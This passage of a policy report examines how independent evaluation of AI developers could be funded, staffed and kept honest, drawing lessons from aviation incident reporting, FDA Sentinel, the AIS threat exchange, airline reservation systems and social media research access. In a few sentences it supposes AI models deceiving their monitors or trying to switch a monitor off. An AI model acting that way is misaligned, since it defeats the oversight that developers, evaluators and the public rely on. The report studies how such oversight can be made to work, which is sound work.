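Anthropic supports pooled or government funding in the long term, and proposed it in June, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. If Anthropic spread its $1 billion evenly over five years, it would spend $200 million a year, so a few developers could easily fund today's non-profits. The fund could also buy tokens, so evaluators would no longer rely on free ones, but it could not buy access to an unreleased model that the developer refused to share. If contributions were voluntary, some companies might leave the cost to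 others. The fund would also need managers whom the developers could not replace, or evaluators would still have reason to please the developers as a group.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body to both accredit and fund evaluators. That would give the body a lot of power over evaluators, which would be risky if the government or a few donors controlled it.

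Experts quoted by Reuters worry that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. If a third party chose instead, the developer would have to open its systems to people it might not trust. A limited veto might make this acceptable. The third party could offer a short list of qualified evaluators, and the developer could reject one for a stated security reason or conflict of interest. The chosen evaluator would serve a fixed term of perhaps two years, which the developer could end early only for a serious breach. The evaluator could then publish a damaging finding in the first year without losing its position for the second.

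Some specialities may have only one qualified evaluator, so the third party has no choice to make. That scarcity gives some protection, because the developer can't shop around either. Duflo and colleagues think that reputation gives auditors better incentives in markets with few firms, but they add that recent American history shows reputation is not enough without oversight.

**Rotation.** Gujarat's old system barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, but auditors still reported falsely. A firm that left one plant needed work at another, and a reputation for leniency helped it get hired. Rotation would have a similar weakness in AI if developers kept choosing their evaluators. It would also lose the evaluator's knowledge of a company's systems, which is much of the value of coming back. Rotating individual researchers within the same organisation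 would keep more of that knowledge while making close personal ties less likely.

Brundage and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. An evaluator who hopes to join a developer soon may hesitate to embarrass it. A cooling-off period could also ease developers' fear of losing secrets to a rival. But it would make hiring harder for evaluation organizations, which already struggle to compete with AI companies' pay.

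Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation, modelled on the non-profit board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Such a body could order backchecks by a second evaluator. Gujarat's rate of 20% would need adjusting for a small field. If there were five major evaluations a year and each had an independent one-in-five chance of a backcheck, about a third of years would pass with none. Choosing one of the five at random every year would avoid this, and no evaluator would know in advance that its work would go unchecked. The second evaluator should also have different funders and board members from the first, or it may have the same reasons to go easy on a developer.

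## Which shared data systems have lasted, and why?

Developers and evaluators have shared data on the present scale for only a year or two, so it is too early to tell which of their arrangements will last. Airlines, health insurers and companies that defend computer networks have shared sensitive records for much longer. They do this through inter-organisational systems, which are information systems that separate organisations use to exchange or pool data.

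Much of the early research on these systems described how information technology helped competing firms cooperate. Kumar and van Dissel (1996), in *Sustainable collaboration*, warned that such cooperation can turn into conflict if nobody manages it. They sorted the systems by three types of dependence between members, taken from older organisation theory.

| Dependence | How members are linked | Typical conflict | Governance it needs |
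|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | All use a common resource but otherwise work separately | Some take without contributing, or contribute bad data | Common standards and rules |
| Sequential | One member's output is the next member's input | A late or faulty delivery holds up the next member | Standards and rules, plus plans and schedules |
| Reciprocal | Each member's output repeatedly becomes the other's input | Disputes over matters that no contract foresaw | Frequent contact and mutual adjustment |

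Conflict becomes more likely as dependence moves from pooled to reciprocal, because written rules cover less of what the members do.

AI evaluation can take any of these forms. A benchmark that many developers use is a pooled resource. A short test before a release is mostly sequential, since the developer hands over a model and the evaluator hands back a report. UK AISI's long collaboration with OpenAI was reciprocal, because each attack led to a stronger safeguard, which led to a new attack. Embedded assessments are also reciprocal, since evaluators can't list in advance every log they will need and have to keep negotiating with the developer during the work. The deepest arrangements in AI are therefore probably the most prone to disputes.

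A later paper, *Understanding computer‐mediated interorganizational collaboration*, added three kinds of behaviour to the scheme: sharing knowledge, making decisions together and governing conflict. AI agreements seem weakest at governing conflict. METR may dispute a redaction at Anthropic, for example, but apparently no outside body decides who is right.

*Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (Wu and Konstantinidis, 2025) uses a definition of data sharing in which recipients are usually not the provider's direct competitors, and the provider expects money or another benefit in return. Airlines and security companies are exceptions because they pool data with rivals. Most of the systems below are also pooled, so they should be easier to keep going than an embedded assessment.

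### Aviation: why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low their clearance allowed them to fly. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

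The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up an incident reporting programme in 1975 and promised limited immunity to people who used it. Pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked the space agency NASA, which had aviation expertise and no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System in April 1976 with FAA funding.

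A report goes through four steps:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA an account of an incident, with a name and contact details.
2. NASA's analysts read it and may call the reporter with questions.
3. NASA returns the part of the form with the reporter's identity and removes other identifying details from the report.
4. Selected reports go into a public database, and NASA sends alerts about urgent hazards to the FAA and others who can fix them.

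The FAA does not use these reports to punish people. If it learns of a violation some other way, a person who reported the incident within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, provided the violation was inadvertent and was the person's first in five years. Accidents and crimes get no protection. Pilots therefore have a reason to report out of self-interest, as well as to make flying safer.

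NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early years and around 100,000 a year, or about 8,000 a month, by the late 2010s. This growth is good evidence that reporters still trusted NASA after forty years. It doesn't show that flying became more dangerous, because online forms made reporting easier and more people learned that reporters were protected.

Airlines began adding their own reporting programmes in the 1990s. The airline, the employees' union and the FAA sign an agreement, and one representative of each sits on a committee that tries to agree on a response to every report. The response is usually extra training or a change in procedure. An airline learns much more from these reports than from those sent to NASA, because it can investigate the event with the people involved.

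Several of these programmes broke down. American Airlines' programme for pilots, which had begun in 1994, lapsed in October 2008, and those at Delta, Comair and US Airways stopped at about the same time. The unions complained that managers had used the programmes to discipline pilots. At American, the dispute also came during difficult contract talks.

The FAA's promise had not changed. It protected pilots from the regulator, but their employers could still discipline or dismiss them. The committees also needed three parties to keep agreeing, which is much closer to reciprocal than to pooled dependence. By contrast, a pilot who distrusted the airline could still report to NASA. American and Delta later restored their programmes, so a breakdown of trust need not be permanent, at least where the parties have to go on working together.

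### Pooling the airlines' data

In 2007 the FAA and the airlines began to pool data in the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing system (ASIAS). MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, operates it. ASIAS combines reports from airlines' reporting programmes with recordings of how aircraft flew and the FAA's own data. An airline that lets its reporting programme lapse has no new reports to contribute.

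In the early years the airlines kept their flight recordings, without the pilots' names, on servers at their own sites. MITRE sent queries to those servers and combined the results. A joint board of government and industry representatives decides what to study. An airline can compare its own rate of unstable landings, for example, with the industry average, but it cannot see another airline's rate. The FAA may not use the data to punish an airline or its crews, and in 2012 Congress protected the data from release under freedom of information law.

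Membership grew from a handful of airlines to more than forty, which together operate nearly all American airline flights. Each new member makes the average more useful to the others. An airline that leaves can no longer compare itself with that average, and it saves little because it records most of the data for its own use anyway.

A data-sharing system can keep its members and still fail to prevent an accident. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then searched existing records from October 2021 to December 2024 and found 15,214 occasions when a helicopter and an airliner near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. Airlines and crews had kept sharing data, including voluntary reports of close encounters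 there, but nobody had acted on the pattern in time.

### Sentinel: the question travels to the data

In 2004 the drug company Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx after a trial showed that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Millions of people had already taken it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) depended heavily on doctors, patients and companies to report suspected side effects, and could not easily tell how many other patients had taken a drug safely. In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a system that could examine the records of 100 million people by 2012.

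Sentinel is a network of health insurers and other holders of medical records. A pilot began in 2009, and the FDA announced the full system in 2016. Each member, called a "data partner", converts its records into a common format and keeps them on its own computers, so there is no central database of patients' records. When the FDA has a question, a coordinating centre at the Harvard Pilgrim Health Care Institute writes a program and sends it to the partners. Each partner runs the program behind its own firewall and usually returns only counts or other summaries, which the centre combines.

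The common format takes a lot of work to set up, but partners can reuse it for every later question. The FDA pays them for their work, so Sentinel depends less on goodwill than most voluntary systems. A partner also gives up little control, since it can inspect a program before running it and has no records to retrieve if it leaves.

The pilot reached its target of 100 million people on time, and soon produced results that the FDA could use. After many reports of bleeding in patients taking the new blood thinner dabigatran, the FDA used the pilot to compare it with the older drug warfarin. Serious bleeding did not appear to be more common with dabigatran, and the many reports may have come from doctors paying more attention to a new drug. In 2013 the pilot did find a small increase in a rare bowel obstruction with RotaTeq, a rotavirus vaccine, and the FDA changed the vaccine's label.

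Neither result embarrassed the insurers, whose data is about other companies' products. A warning about a dangerous drug may even save them money. Sentinel therefore shows that organisations will answer outsiders' questions for years if they keep their records and get paid, but it is weak evidence that they would do so when the answers might harm them. Sentinel's main difficulty has been that insurance records often lack details such as laboratory results or the reason for a prescription, and in many cases the FDA has had to order a separate study from the drug's maker.

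### An exchange that lost most of its members

The US government's Automated Indicator Sharing programme (AIS) had many of the same advantages but still shrank. Since 2016 it has let companies and government bodies exchange cyber-threat indicators, technical signs of an attack such as the internet address of a server that hackers use. Membership is free and voluntary. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency runs the exchange, removes the sender's identity and passes indicators on to other members' computers in real time. Software checks for personal information, and a person reviews anything it flags.

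DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, gives the membership and the number of indicators for each year:

| Year | Federal members | Other members | Total | Indicators shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 188 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 252 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 268 | 4.6 |
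| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 105 | 10.3 |

The number of members fell by half between 2020 and 2021, but the number of indicators fell by less than a fifth. The next year, only 15 more members left, but the number of indicators fell by 92% because one federal agency that had been sharing about 9 million of them stopped.

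In 2024 the inspector general blamed the falling membership partly on the lack of a strategy to recruit and keep members that produce data. The large federal contributor had left because of "unspecified security concerns", according to the inspector general's report as quoted by The Record, a cyber security news site. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* also emphasized outreach.

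Poor outreach explains the shortage of new members better than it explains why half the existing members left in a year. The quality of the information may have contributed more to those departures. DHS OIG (2022) found that membership was still growing in 2019 and 2020, but the overall quality of the information had barely improved. Few members were contributing indicators, and the agency had too few staff to train and support them. Members also told the agency they struggled to pick out the indicators relevant to their industry. A bank gets little benefit from millions of warnings if it cannot tell which ones concern banks, and false alarms take up its analysts' time.

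The agency introduced a new technical format in March 2022 and shut down the old version of the exchange in May 2023. It also began to score indicators so that members could filter them. Many commercial security products did not fully support the new format, and some of the 47 members that left between 2022 and 2023 may not have switched to it, although the inspector general did not give this as a reason.

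The recovery in 2024 came mostly from one private security platform, which joined in March and added more than 4 million indicators to each of two collections, one for federal agencies and a public one for all members. It supplied 83% of the federal collection and 89% of the public one. Without it, the year's total would have been about 1.5 million, not much above 2023. The platform gathers data from its own customers, so more organisations were contributing than the figures show, but their contributions would all disappear if the platform left.

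The inspector general also asked 135 members for their views. Only ten replied, all private organisations. Those it interviewed found the exchange useful, but members who had left or lost interest were probably the least likely to answer.

### Did the members stop sharing, or just leave the exchange?

American organisations continued to share threat information despite the decline of AIS. IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), a review by the inspectors general of seven federal bodies, found that sharing improved in 2023 and 2024. Officials and companies also used email, written reports, websites and meetings, and the intelligence agencies had a separate system for top-secret indicators. The Treasury did not use AIS to receive indicators.

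Some organisations may have preferred these channels because they could choose who received the information. Federal agencies told the cybersecurity agency they were reluctant to add data to the public collection. Some had rules that only let them share within their own sector, and AIS offered no separate group for that sector. Others did not want to spend staff time preparing data for outsiders, or doubted they had anything new to contribute.

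The legal protection was in force throughout the decline. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects a private organisation from lawsuits over sharing indicators, provided it shares them in the approved way. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) lists further protections, including an exemption from antitrust law, confidential treatment of commercial information and priority over conflicting state laws. These protections removed reasons not to share but did not make the indicators more useful.

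The Act's protections have been uncertain since September 2025. The Act had a ten-year limit and lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown. It lapsed again briefly in early 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). In February, Congress renewed it retroactively to the original expiry date, and later extended it to 11 December 2026.

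Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) noted that the first lapse seems to have had only a limited effect on sharing. Companies may have expected a quick renewal, or had contracts and habits that kept them sharing for a few weeks. A longer lapse could have a larger effect. The cybersecurity agency expected the number of indicators to fall if the Act expired for good. Retroactive renewal also does little to encourage sharing during a lapse, because a company's lawyers can't know at the time whether Congress will grant it.

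Industry support for the Act remains strong. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks and utilities are among those asking for an extension to 2035. The House of Representatives has included an extension in its annual defence bill. The Senate had not begun to debate its own version of that bill by November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, insists that any long renewal include a free speech provision. In early December, negotiators were discussing another temporary measure to fund the government, the kind of measure Congress had used to extend the Act before.

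### Conditions that recur

The three fields have five conditions in common, though each system meets them to a different degree.

| Condition | Aviation | Sentinel | AIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful returns to contributors | Protection for people who report; comparisons for airlines | Payment | Free indicators, often hard to filter |
| A neutral holder | NASA and MITRE | A research institute coordinates, and partners keep the records | A government security agency |
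| Limits on punitive use | Strong against the regulator, weaker against employers | Rarely needed, since findings concern other companies' products | Strong, but with an expiry date |
| Local control | Airlines help decide how others use their data | Very strong | Members choose what to send, then lose control of it |
| Stable funding | The FAA pays | The FDA pays | About $1 million a month, depending on the agency's priorities |

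Getting useful data back seems to matter most for keeping members. AIS was free and legally protected, but members still left. It also let them receive indicators without contributing any. Credit bureaux commonly address this by giving full data only to lenders that supply it. A similar rule might have produced more indicators in AIS, but it could also have driven out small organisations with none to offer, or encouraged members to send worthless ones.

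Members may distrust a host that competes with them, since it may favour itself. A neutral holder removes that reason for distrust but not others, such as security. The large federal contributor left AIS over security concerns, and METR's independence from developers didn't prevent the theft of its key.

Limits on punishment work only if they apply to everyone who can punish. The airline programmes failed because pilots feared their managers, and the FAA's promise did not bind those managers. Employees of AI companies may be in a similar position. A law that protected a developer from penalties for what evaluators found would not protect an engineer who feared being fired for talking to the evaluators.

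Local control makes organisations more willing to join, but it can also reduce how much they share. Federal members of AIS could keep their indicators out of the public collection, and some preferred to. Sentinel avoids much of this problem because the FDA chooses the question and the partner controls only the records. An AI evaluator would similarly need to choose its own questions, even if the developer ran the tests.

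Funding that looks secure can become uncertain when somebody has to justify it. At $1 million a month, AIS cost about $114,000 a year for each of its 105 members in 2024. In 2025 its managers still had no approved plan for AIS if the Act expired. Zable and Verhulst heard similar worries about public data from practitioners. They describe a growing "who pays?" dilemma, because the costs of securing, documenting and maintaining data continue long after an organisation publishes it. AI evaluations have continuing costs too if evaluators are to return, and a donor that pays for a first assessment may be less interested in paying for the fifth.

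### How AI evaluation differs

Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a pool of their data could not hide its members' identities well. If ASIAS data show a problem at one unnamed airline, it could be any of more than forty, but in a pool of four AI developers, a member without the problem could narrow it to three others. A distinctive product or incident can also identify a developer without its name. Losing a member also does more damage to a small pool. AIS lost 92% of its indicators mainly because one of its 150 members stopped contributing, and a pool of four developers would depend almost as heavily on each member from the start.

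AI developers' records are also harder to strip of secrets than airlines' records. An airline can share a recording of an unstable landing without revealing how it sets fares or plans routes. The logs of an AI training run may show both how a model learned to deceive its monitors and how the company made it more capable, so removing the commercial information can also remove the evidence of deception. Sentinel's method of returning only summaries would help with questions an evaluator can state exactly, such as how many of a developer's agents ran without monitoring in March. Like a secure enclave, it would help much less with an open-ended investigation.

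The largest difference from aviation is that an AI evaluator's task includes publishing faults in a named company's product. NASA removes names and ASIAS hides each airline's results because their purpose is to find hazards that everyone can fix. If AI evaluators did the same, developers would have less to fear, but customers and governments could not tell which company had weak safeguards. This secrecy is acceptable in aviation because the FAA inspects airlines separately and the National Transportation Safety Board publishes reports on accidents, whereas voluntary evaluation is often the only outside check on AI.

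Developers could still borrow part of the aviation model by setting up a confidential pool for near misses, separate from evaluations that name the company. If an agent tried and failed to switch off its monitor, for example, the developer could report the attempt to a neutral body, which would remove the company's name and warn the other developers. The report could not lead to a penalty. As with NASA's system, this protection would not cover a serious incident, such as an actual break-in. A developer might join such a pool more readily than accept another public assessment, but it might then cite its membership as a reason to refuse the assessment.

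## What happens when the host has a stake in the results?

The health insurers in Sentinel had little to lose from the FDA's questions, because the answers concerned other companies' products. An AI developer has more at stake, because it lets outsiders use its systems to judge its own product. Airlines that ran the systems through which travel agents sold rival airlines' tickets had as much at stake, as did social media companies that gave researchers data about their platforms.

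### How reservation systems favoured their owners

In the 1970s, after the airlines failed to develop a common system for travel agents, American built its own, SABRE, and United built Apollo. An agent could use either one to compare many airlines' flights on a screen, book a seat and print the ticket. The owners needed their rivals' flights in the system because no airline flew everywhere and few agents had more than one system. By 1983 agents booked about 60% of airline flights, according to *Airline Competition* (1986), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. SABRE and Apollo together handled 70% of the domestic revenue that agents booked.

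The owners programmed the screens to favour their own flights. A federal appeals court gave a hypothetical example in *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B.* (7th Cir. 1985). A customer wants to fly from Denver to New York at around noon. Frontier has a non-stop flight at 12:00, and United has an otherwise identical one at 12:25. If Apollo adds a 30-minute penalty to Frontier's flight, that flight ranks as though it left at 12:30, and United's appears first.

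The agent could still see the real departure times. But the screen showed only eight flights, so such penalties could push a rival's flight onto a second screen that the agent might never open. The court thought the advantage would seem small, but it apparently brought the owners millions of dollars in extra ticket sales.

Some of the bias was harder to see. In comments on the industry's rules in 2003, the Department of Justice explained that the owner controlled when its rivals' new fares and schedules entered the system. The owner's seat information usually came from the same computer, while its rivals' had to travel between computers and was less reliable. Agents therefore had more confidence in bookings on the owner's flights, so even an agent who checked every screen could end up favouring the owner.

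The systems also recorded which agencies booked which flights. The owners had better access to these records than other airlines and could use them to adjust their marketing. When a rival sold a ticket through SABRE, American learned where that rival's customers were.

### Why rivals kept paying

Most travel agents used only one reservation system, so an airline that left SABRE lost easy access to the agents who used it, even if it paid for Apollo. The Department of Justice concluded in 1989 that each system was in effect a monopolist towards the airlines. The problem was worst around an owner's main airport. *Competition in the Airline Computerized Reservation System Industry* (Rezendes, 1988) reports that SABRE had 91% of the market in Dallas, where American was based, and Apollo had 76% in Denver, a base for United.

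Continental tried to leave PARS, one of the smaller systems, in 1984 by refusing to pay its booking fees, but lost so much revenue that it started paying again after six weeks. Southwest managed with a limited listing that did not let agents book its flights directly. Rezendes, testifying for GAO, thought this worked only because Southwest had an established reputation and offered cheap flights on routes that other airlines did not serve.

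The owners could therefore charge other airlines whatever they would pay, and they generally charged their closest competitors the most. Travel agents got a much better deal because they could choose another system. A Department of Transportation study found that the two largest systems charged airlines about twice what it cost to provide a booking, while agents' subscription fees did not cover the cost of the service.

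### The rules of 1984

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated American airlines, introduced rules for airline-owned systems in November 1984. Owners had to:

- display flights without bias;
- share the data the system generated, at a reasonable cost;
- charge all airlines the same booking fees.

The rules also limited agents' contracts to five years and stopped owners from forbidding agents to use a second system.

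The owners complied with the third rule partly by raising fees. GAO found that some airlines' fees rose by as much as 264% at Apollo and 600% at SABRE, although others paid less than before. Republic Airlines challenged the ban on unequal fees in court because its fees had gone up. The higher fees helped replace income the owners no longer earned from biased screens.

They also kept much of the extra business. The owners estimated that having a system increased their airline revenue by 9% to 24% before the rules and by 9% to 15% afterwards. The Department of Transportation's estimate for the later period was higher, at 12% to 40%. The department attributed the remaining advantage to a "halo effect", in which agents sent more passengers to the airline that supplied their system because they had a continuing business relationship with it.

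Technical differences may have contributed too. GAO later reported that an owner's flights could still be easier and more reliable to book because its internal reservations shared hardware and software with the system. The owners and other airlines agreed that such differences should be eliminated, but disagreed about how many there were and how much they mattered.

By 2003 the Department of Justice thought the bans on bias had worked without serious enforcement problems. It was much less impressed by the rules meant to reduce the systems' power. No new competitor had appeared, the number of systems had fallen from six to four, and booking fees had kept rising. A regulator can check the order of flights on a screen more easily than it can give airlines an alternative to the existing systems. Similarly, an agreement between an AI developer and an evaluator can require the developer to let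 the evaluator report every redaction, but it cannot give the evaluator another source of access to the model.

At first, almost all the airlines that bought booking data under the data-sharing rule were large. Some smaller airlines and travel agencies complained that the buyers used the data to find agencies that sold a rival's tickets and then pressed those agencies to stop. American and Delta denied misusing it. The Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* found too little evidence to restrict the data, but acknowledged that agencies would be reluctant to complain because an airline could retaliate. A lack of complaints about an AI company is equally weak evidence of good conduct if its staff fear for their jobs or its evaluators fear losing access.

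### Separate owners, then no rules

American Airlines gave up SABRE in March 2000. The travel company Cendant bought all of Galileo, the company behind Apollo, in October 2001, and three airlines sold the Worldspan system to private investors in June 2003. After that, no US airline owned any of the systems, though three European airlines still owned part of a fourth, Amadeus.

The Department of Transportation decided this removed the main basis for the rules, since an independent system had no airline of its own to favour. Most of the rules expired on 31 January 2004. The department worried that the systems might now sell the best places on the screen, so it kept the ban on display bias until 31 July to give the industry time to prepare. The Department of Justice had recommended keeping that ban. Travel management companies warned corporate customers to watch for biased displays, according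 to Business Travel News' *GDSs Rework Pricing As DOT Discards Regulations* (2004).

The best-known dispute since then was between Sabre and American Airlines, which had built the system. In January 2011, while the two companies were arguing over how American sold its tickets, Sabre moved American's flights to less prominent places in its displays. American sued, and they settled in 2012. Separate ownership had removed Sabre's reason to favour American, but Sabre still had booking fees to protect. A neutral host for AI evaluations could also have interests of its own, such as keeping the developers that pay it as customers.

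### Power can make a partner join, but not share willingly

The airlines stayed in the systems for decades because they had to. When the internet gave them another way to reach customers, many withheld their cheapest fares from the systems and offered them only on their own websites. The systems had enough power to keep the airlines as members, but they had to pay for the airlines' best data. Sabre offered a 10% discount on booking fees, guaranteed for three years, to airlines that supplied all their published fares, and American, Delta, United and several others accepted.

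Paul Hart and Carol Saunders described a similar pattern in electronic data interchange, in which companies' computers exchange standard documents such as purchase orders. A large customer can make its suppliers adopt such a system. *Power and Trust* argues that suppliers forced to join may feel vulnerable, because the system gives an outsider easier access to their information. They then resist using it for anything more. If the customer treats adoption as a chance to build trust, the two sides can extend the system to new kinds of work.

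*Themes of Power and Trust in EDI Relationships* (Hart and Saunders, 1993) surveyed suppliers of a large chemical company and an office supply firm. Suppliers that trusted the customer more also shared more information (a correlation of 0.60, where 1 is a perfect match). Suppliers that expected the relationship to continue trusted the customer more (0.63). If trust works the same way in AI, a promise of future rounds could lead to more sharing in the current one.

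Hart and Saunders (1998), in *Emerging Electronic Partnerships*, found that suppliers sent fewer documents and fewer kinds of document where customers had more power. Greater trust was associated with more kinds of document, but not with more documents overall. The number of orders probably depends on how much the companies trade, whereas the range of documents better reflects what a supplier is willing to reveal.

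Customers could also offer something in return. Son, Narasimhan and Riggins (2005), in *Effects of Relational Factors and Channel Climate on EDI Usage*, surveyed 233 suppliers of an American home improvement retailer. Suppliers' use of electronic data interchange (EDI) increased in volume and variety where the retailer had invested in helping them with the system, but not where it had used its power over them.

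These studies cannot establish cause and effect with much confidence. A customer may put pressure on suppliers because they are already reluctant, and successful sharing may create trust as well as result from it. But the findings fit what the airlines did and OpenAI's limited pilots of November 2026. Pressure on a developer may secure an announcement and a first visit, but an evaluator that needs candid staff and complete logs also needs the developer to want the work to succeed.

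### What social media companies gave researchers

In a reservation system, the owner's rivals supplied the data and the owner decided how to show it. Social media companies, like AI developers, hold the data themselves, so they could also stop sharing it.

| Access | What the host gave | What it withdrew or left out | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Science One, from 2018 | Statistics on links that people shared on Facebook | About half of US users, missing until 2021 | A technical error, according to Facebook |
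| Twitter's free access | Public posts in bulk, with a special academic service from 2021 | Free access, in 2023 | A new owner and falling revenue |
| CrowdTangle | A free tool for tracking public posts on Facebook and Instagram | The whole tool, in 2024, with a more restricted replacement | Embarrassing lists of popular posts, then a dispute inside the company |
| Study of the 2020 US election | Experiments on consenting users, and help from Meta's researchers | Raw data, which the academics never received | Terms set at the start |

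Facebook and a group of academics announced Social Science One in April 2018, weeks after news broke that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. On paper, the terms limited Facebook's influence. Social Science One's *Facebook Project FAQ* says that Facebook could reject a proposal or publication only if it broke the law or endangered users' privacy. Foundations paid the academics. If Facebook withheld relevant data, Social Science One had the right and the obligation to tell the public.

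The main dataset arrived in February 2020, much later than planned and after the foundations had threatened to withdraw. In 2021 Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, noticed that the dataset's figures did not match Facebook's published report on its most widely viewed posts. The dataset had left out the roughly half of American users whose political leanings Facebook could not identify. Facebook apologised. Studies that had used the American figures were now in doubt, some of them after more than a year of work.

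There is no good evidence that Facebook left these users out on purpose. But Social Science One could not fulfil its duty to report withheld data while nobody outside Facebook knew the data was missing. Giglietto could find the error only because Facebook had released a second set of figures. An AI evaluator can check for similar gaps by asking for records of the same events from two separate systems, such as a model's transcripts and the computing logs for the same period.

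Twitter had long let outsiders collect public posts for free, and in January 2021 it introduced a more generous free service for academics. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022. In February 2023, Twitter gave one week's notice that free access would end, though the change took longer. The largest new packages reportedly started at $42,000 a month, far more than most university research groups could pay.

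In 2016 Facebook bought CrowdTangle, a tool that showed which public posts were attracting the most reactions, comments and shares. Newsrooms and researchers used it widely. In 2020 the journalist Kevin Roose began using it to publish a daily list of the ten most popular American posts with links, and most of them were often from right-wing commentators. Some Facebook executives objected that the list measured reactions, not how many people had seen a post. The company broke up the CrowdTangle team in 2021, stopped accepting new users in early 2022 and closed the tool in August 2024, less than three months before a presidential election. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, shows how many times a post was viewed, which CrowdTangle did not. But academics and non-profit researchers have to apply for access, and most news organisations cannot use it.

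### "Independence by permission"

Meta, then called Facebook, gave outsiders its deepest access in a study of the 2020 election. Two professors, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, led the outside team and chose 15 more academics (Facebook, 2020). In their experiments, some consenting users stopped using Facebook or Instagram for a while, others saw posts in chronological order instead of ranked by the company's algorithm, and others saw no reshared posts.

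The project also had an independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin-Madison. He spent more than 500 hours in its meetings and conducted 41 interviews with Meta's researchers and members of the academic team. In the journal *Science* in 2023, he called the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but said the project should not be a model for others because it had "independence by permission".

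*Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023) describes a partnership in which academics had the final say on methods, interpretation and wording. Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds. It also would not let the academics test new designs for its platforms, only changes such as switching to a chronological feed. They could therefore find out whether the existing algorithm did harm, but not whether a better one would do less.

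Meta paid for the study, but the academics took no money from it, which unexpectedly limited their access to the data. Academics who work with social media companies often become temporary employees, which lets them use the raw data. Because this team did not, it had to rely on Meta's researchers to run the analyses, although it could check the code and watch them work. METR, by contrast, has access close to an employee's at Anthropic without being paid.

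The academics also depended on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed. One team asked for data on who follows whom and was told it was unavailable. After *Science* accepted the paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that another team on the project was using a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether this was a misunderstanding. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything more. He did see them readily offer suggestions about methods.

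Meta also influenced which results came out first. The project planned 17 papers, and Meta's researchers recommended starting with the experiments, which they had told Wagner were probably the least likely to find large effects. The first four papers appeared in July 2023, and many headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for political polarisation. There were also innocent reasons for the order, since experiments are quicker to analyse and leading journals like them. The academics agreed to it, and Wagner did not find definite evidence of manipulation. But it delayed a broad study of political information on Facebook that could have had priority.

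Meta could not change the papers, but it was still free to describe them publicly. Nick Clegg, then its head of global affairs, wrote that they added to evidence that key features of its platforms "alone" do not cause harmful polarisation. Wagner said some of Clegg's claims went beyond the findings. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research* reports that academics who had produced the studies also disagreed with Meta's account. Meta had wanted to publish Clegg's statement before the papers came out, and waited only because Stroud and Tucker objected. An AI evaluator with full editorial independence could face the same problem if the developer's summary reaches the press first.

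Meta says in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". This is nearly true of their conclusions, but not of their choice of data or experiments.

A later dispute was about whether the experiments took place under normal conditions. Around the election, Meta made emergency changes to limit misinformation on its platforms, known as "break glass" measures. According to a 2024 letter in *Science*, the standard algorithm was therefore showing less misinformation than usual when the academics compared it with the chronological feed. If so, the study may have underestimated the algorithm's normal effects. Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures* objects that Meta should not decide when and to whom it discloses such measures. An AI developer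 could affect an evaluation in the same way by tightening its monitoring just before the evaluators arrive, even if it did so for good reasons.

### Did costly findings end the sharing?

CrowdTangle is the clearest case of a host ending access after embarrassing results. In the stay-or-leave model, a damaging finding is a one-time loss that the developer weighs against later gains. Roose's list instead embarrassed Meta every day, which reduced the value of every future round. Meta got little in return from the journalists who used the tool. But three years passed between the dispute and the closure, and Meta had a reasonable case that view counts give a better picture of what people see.

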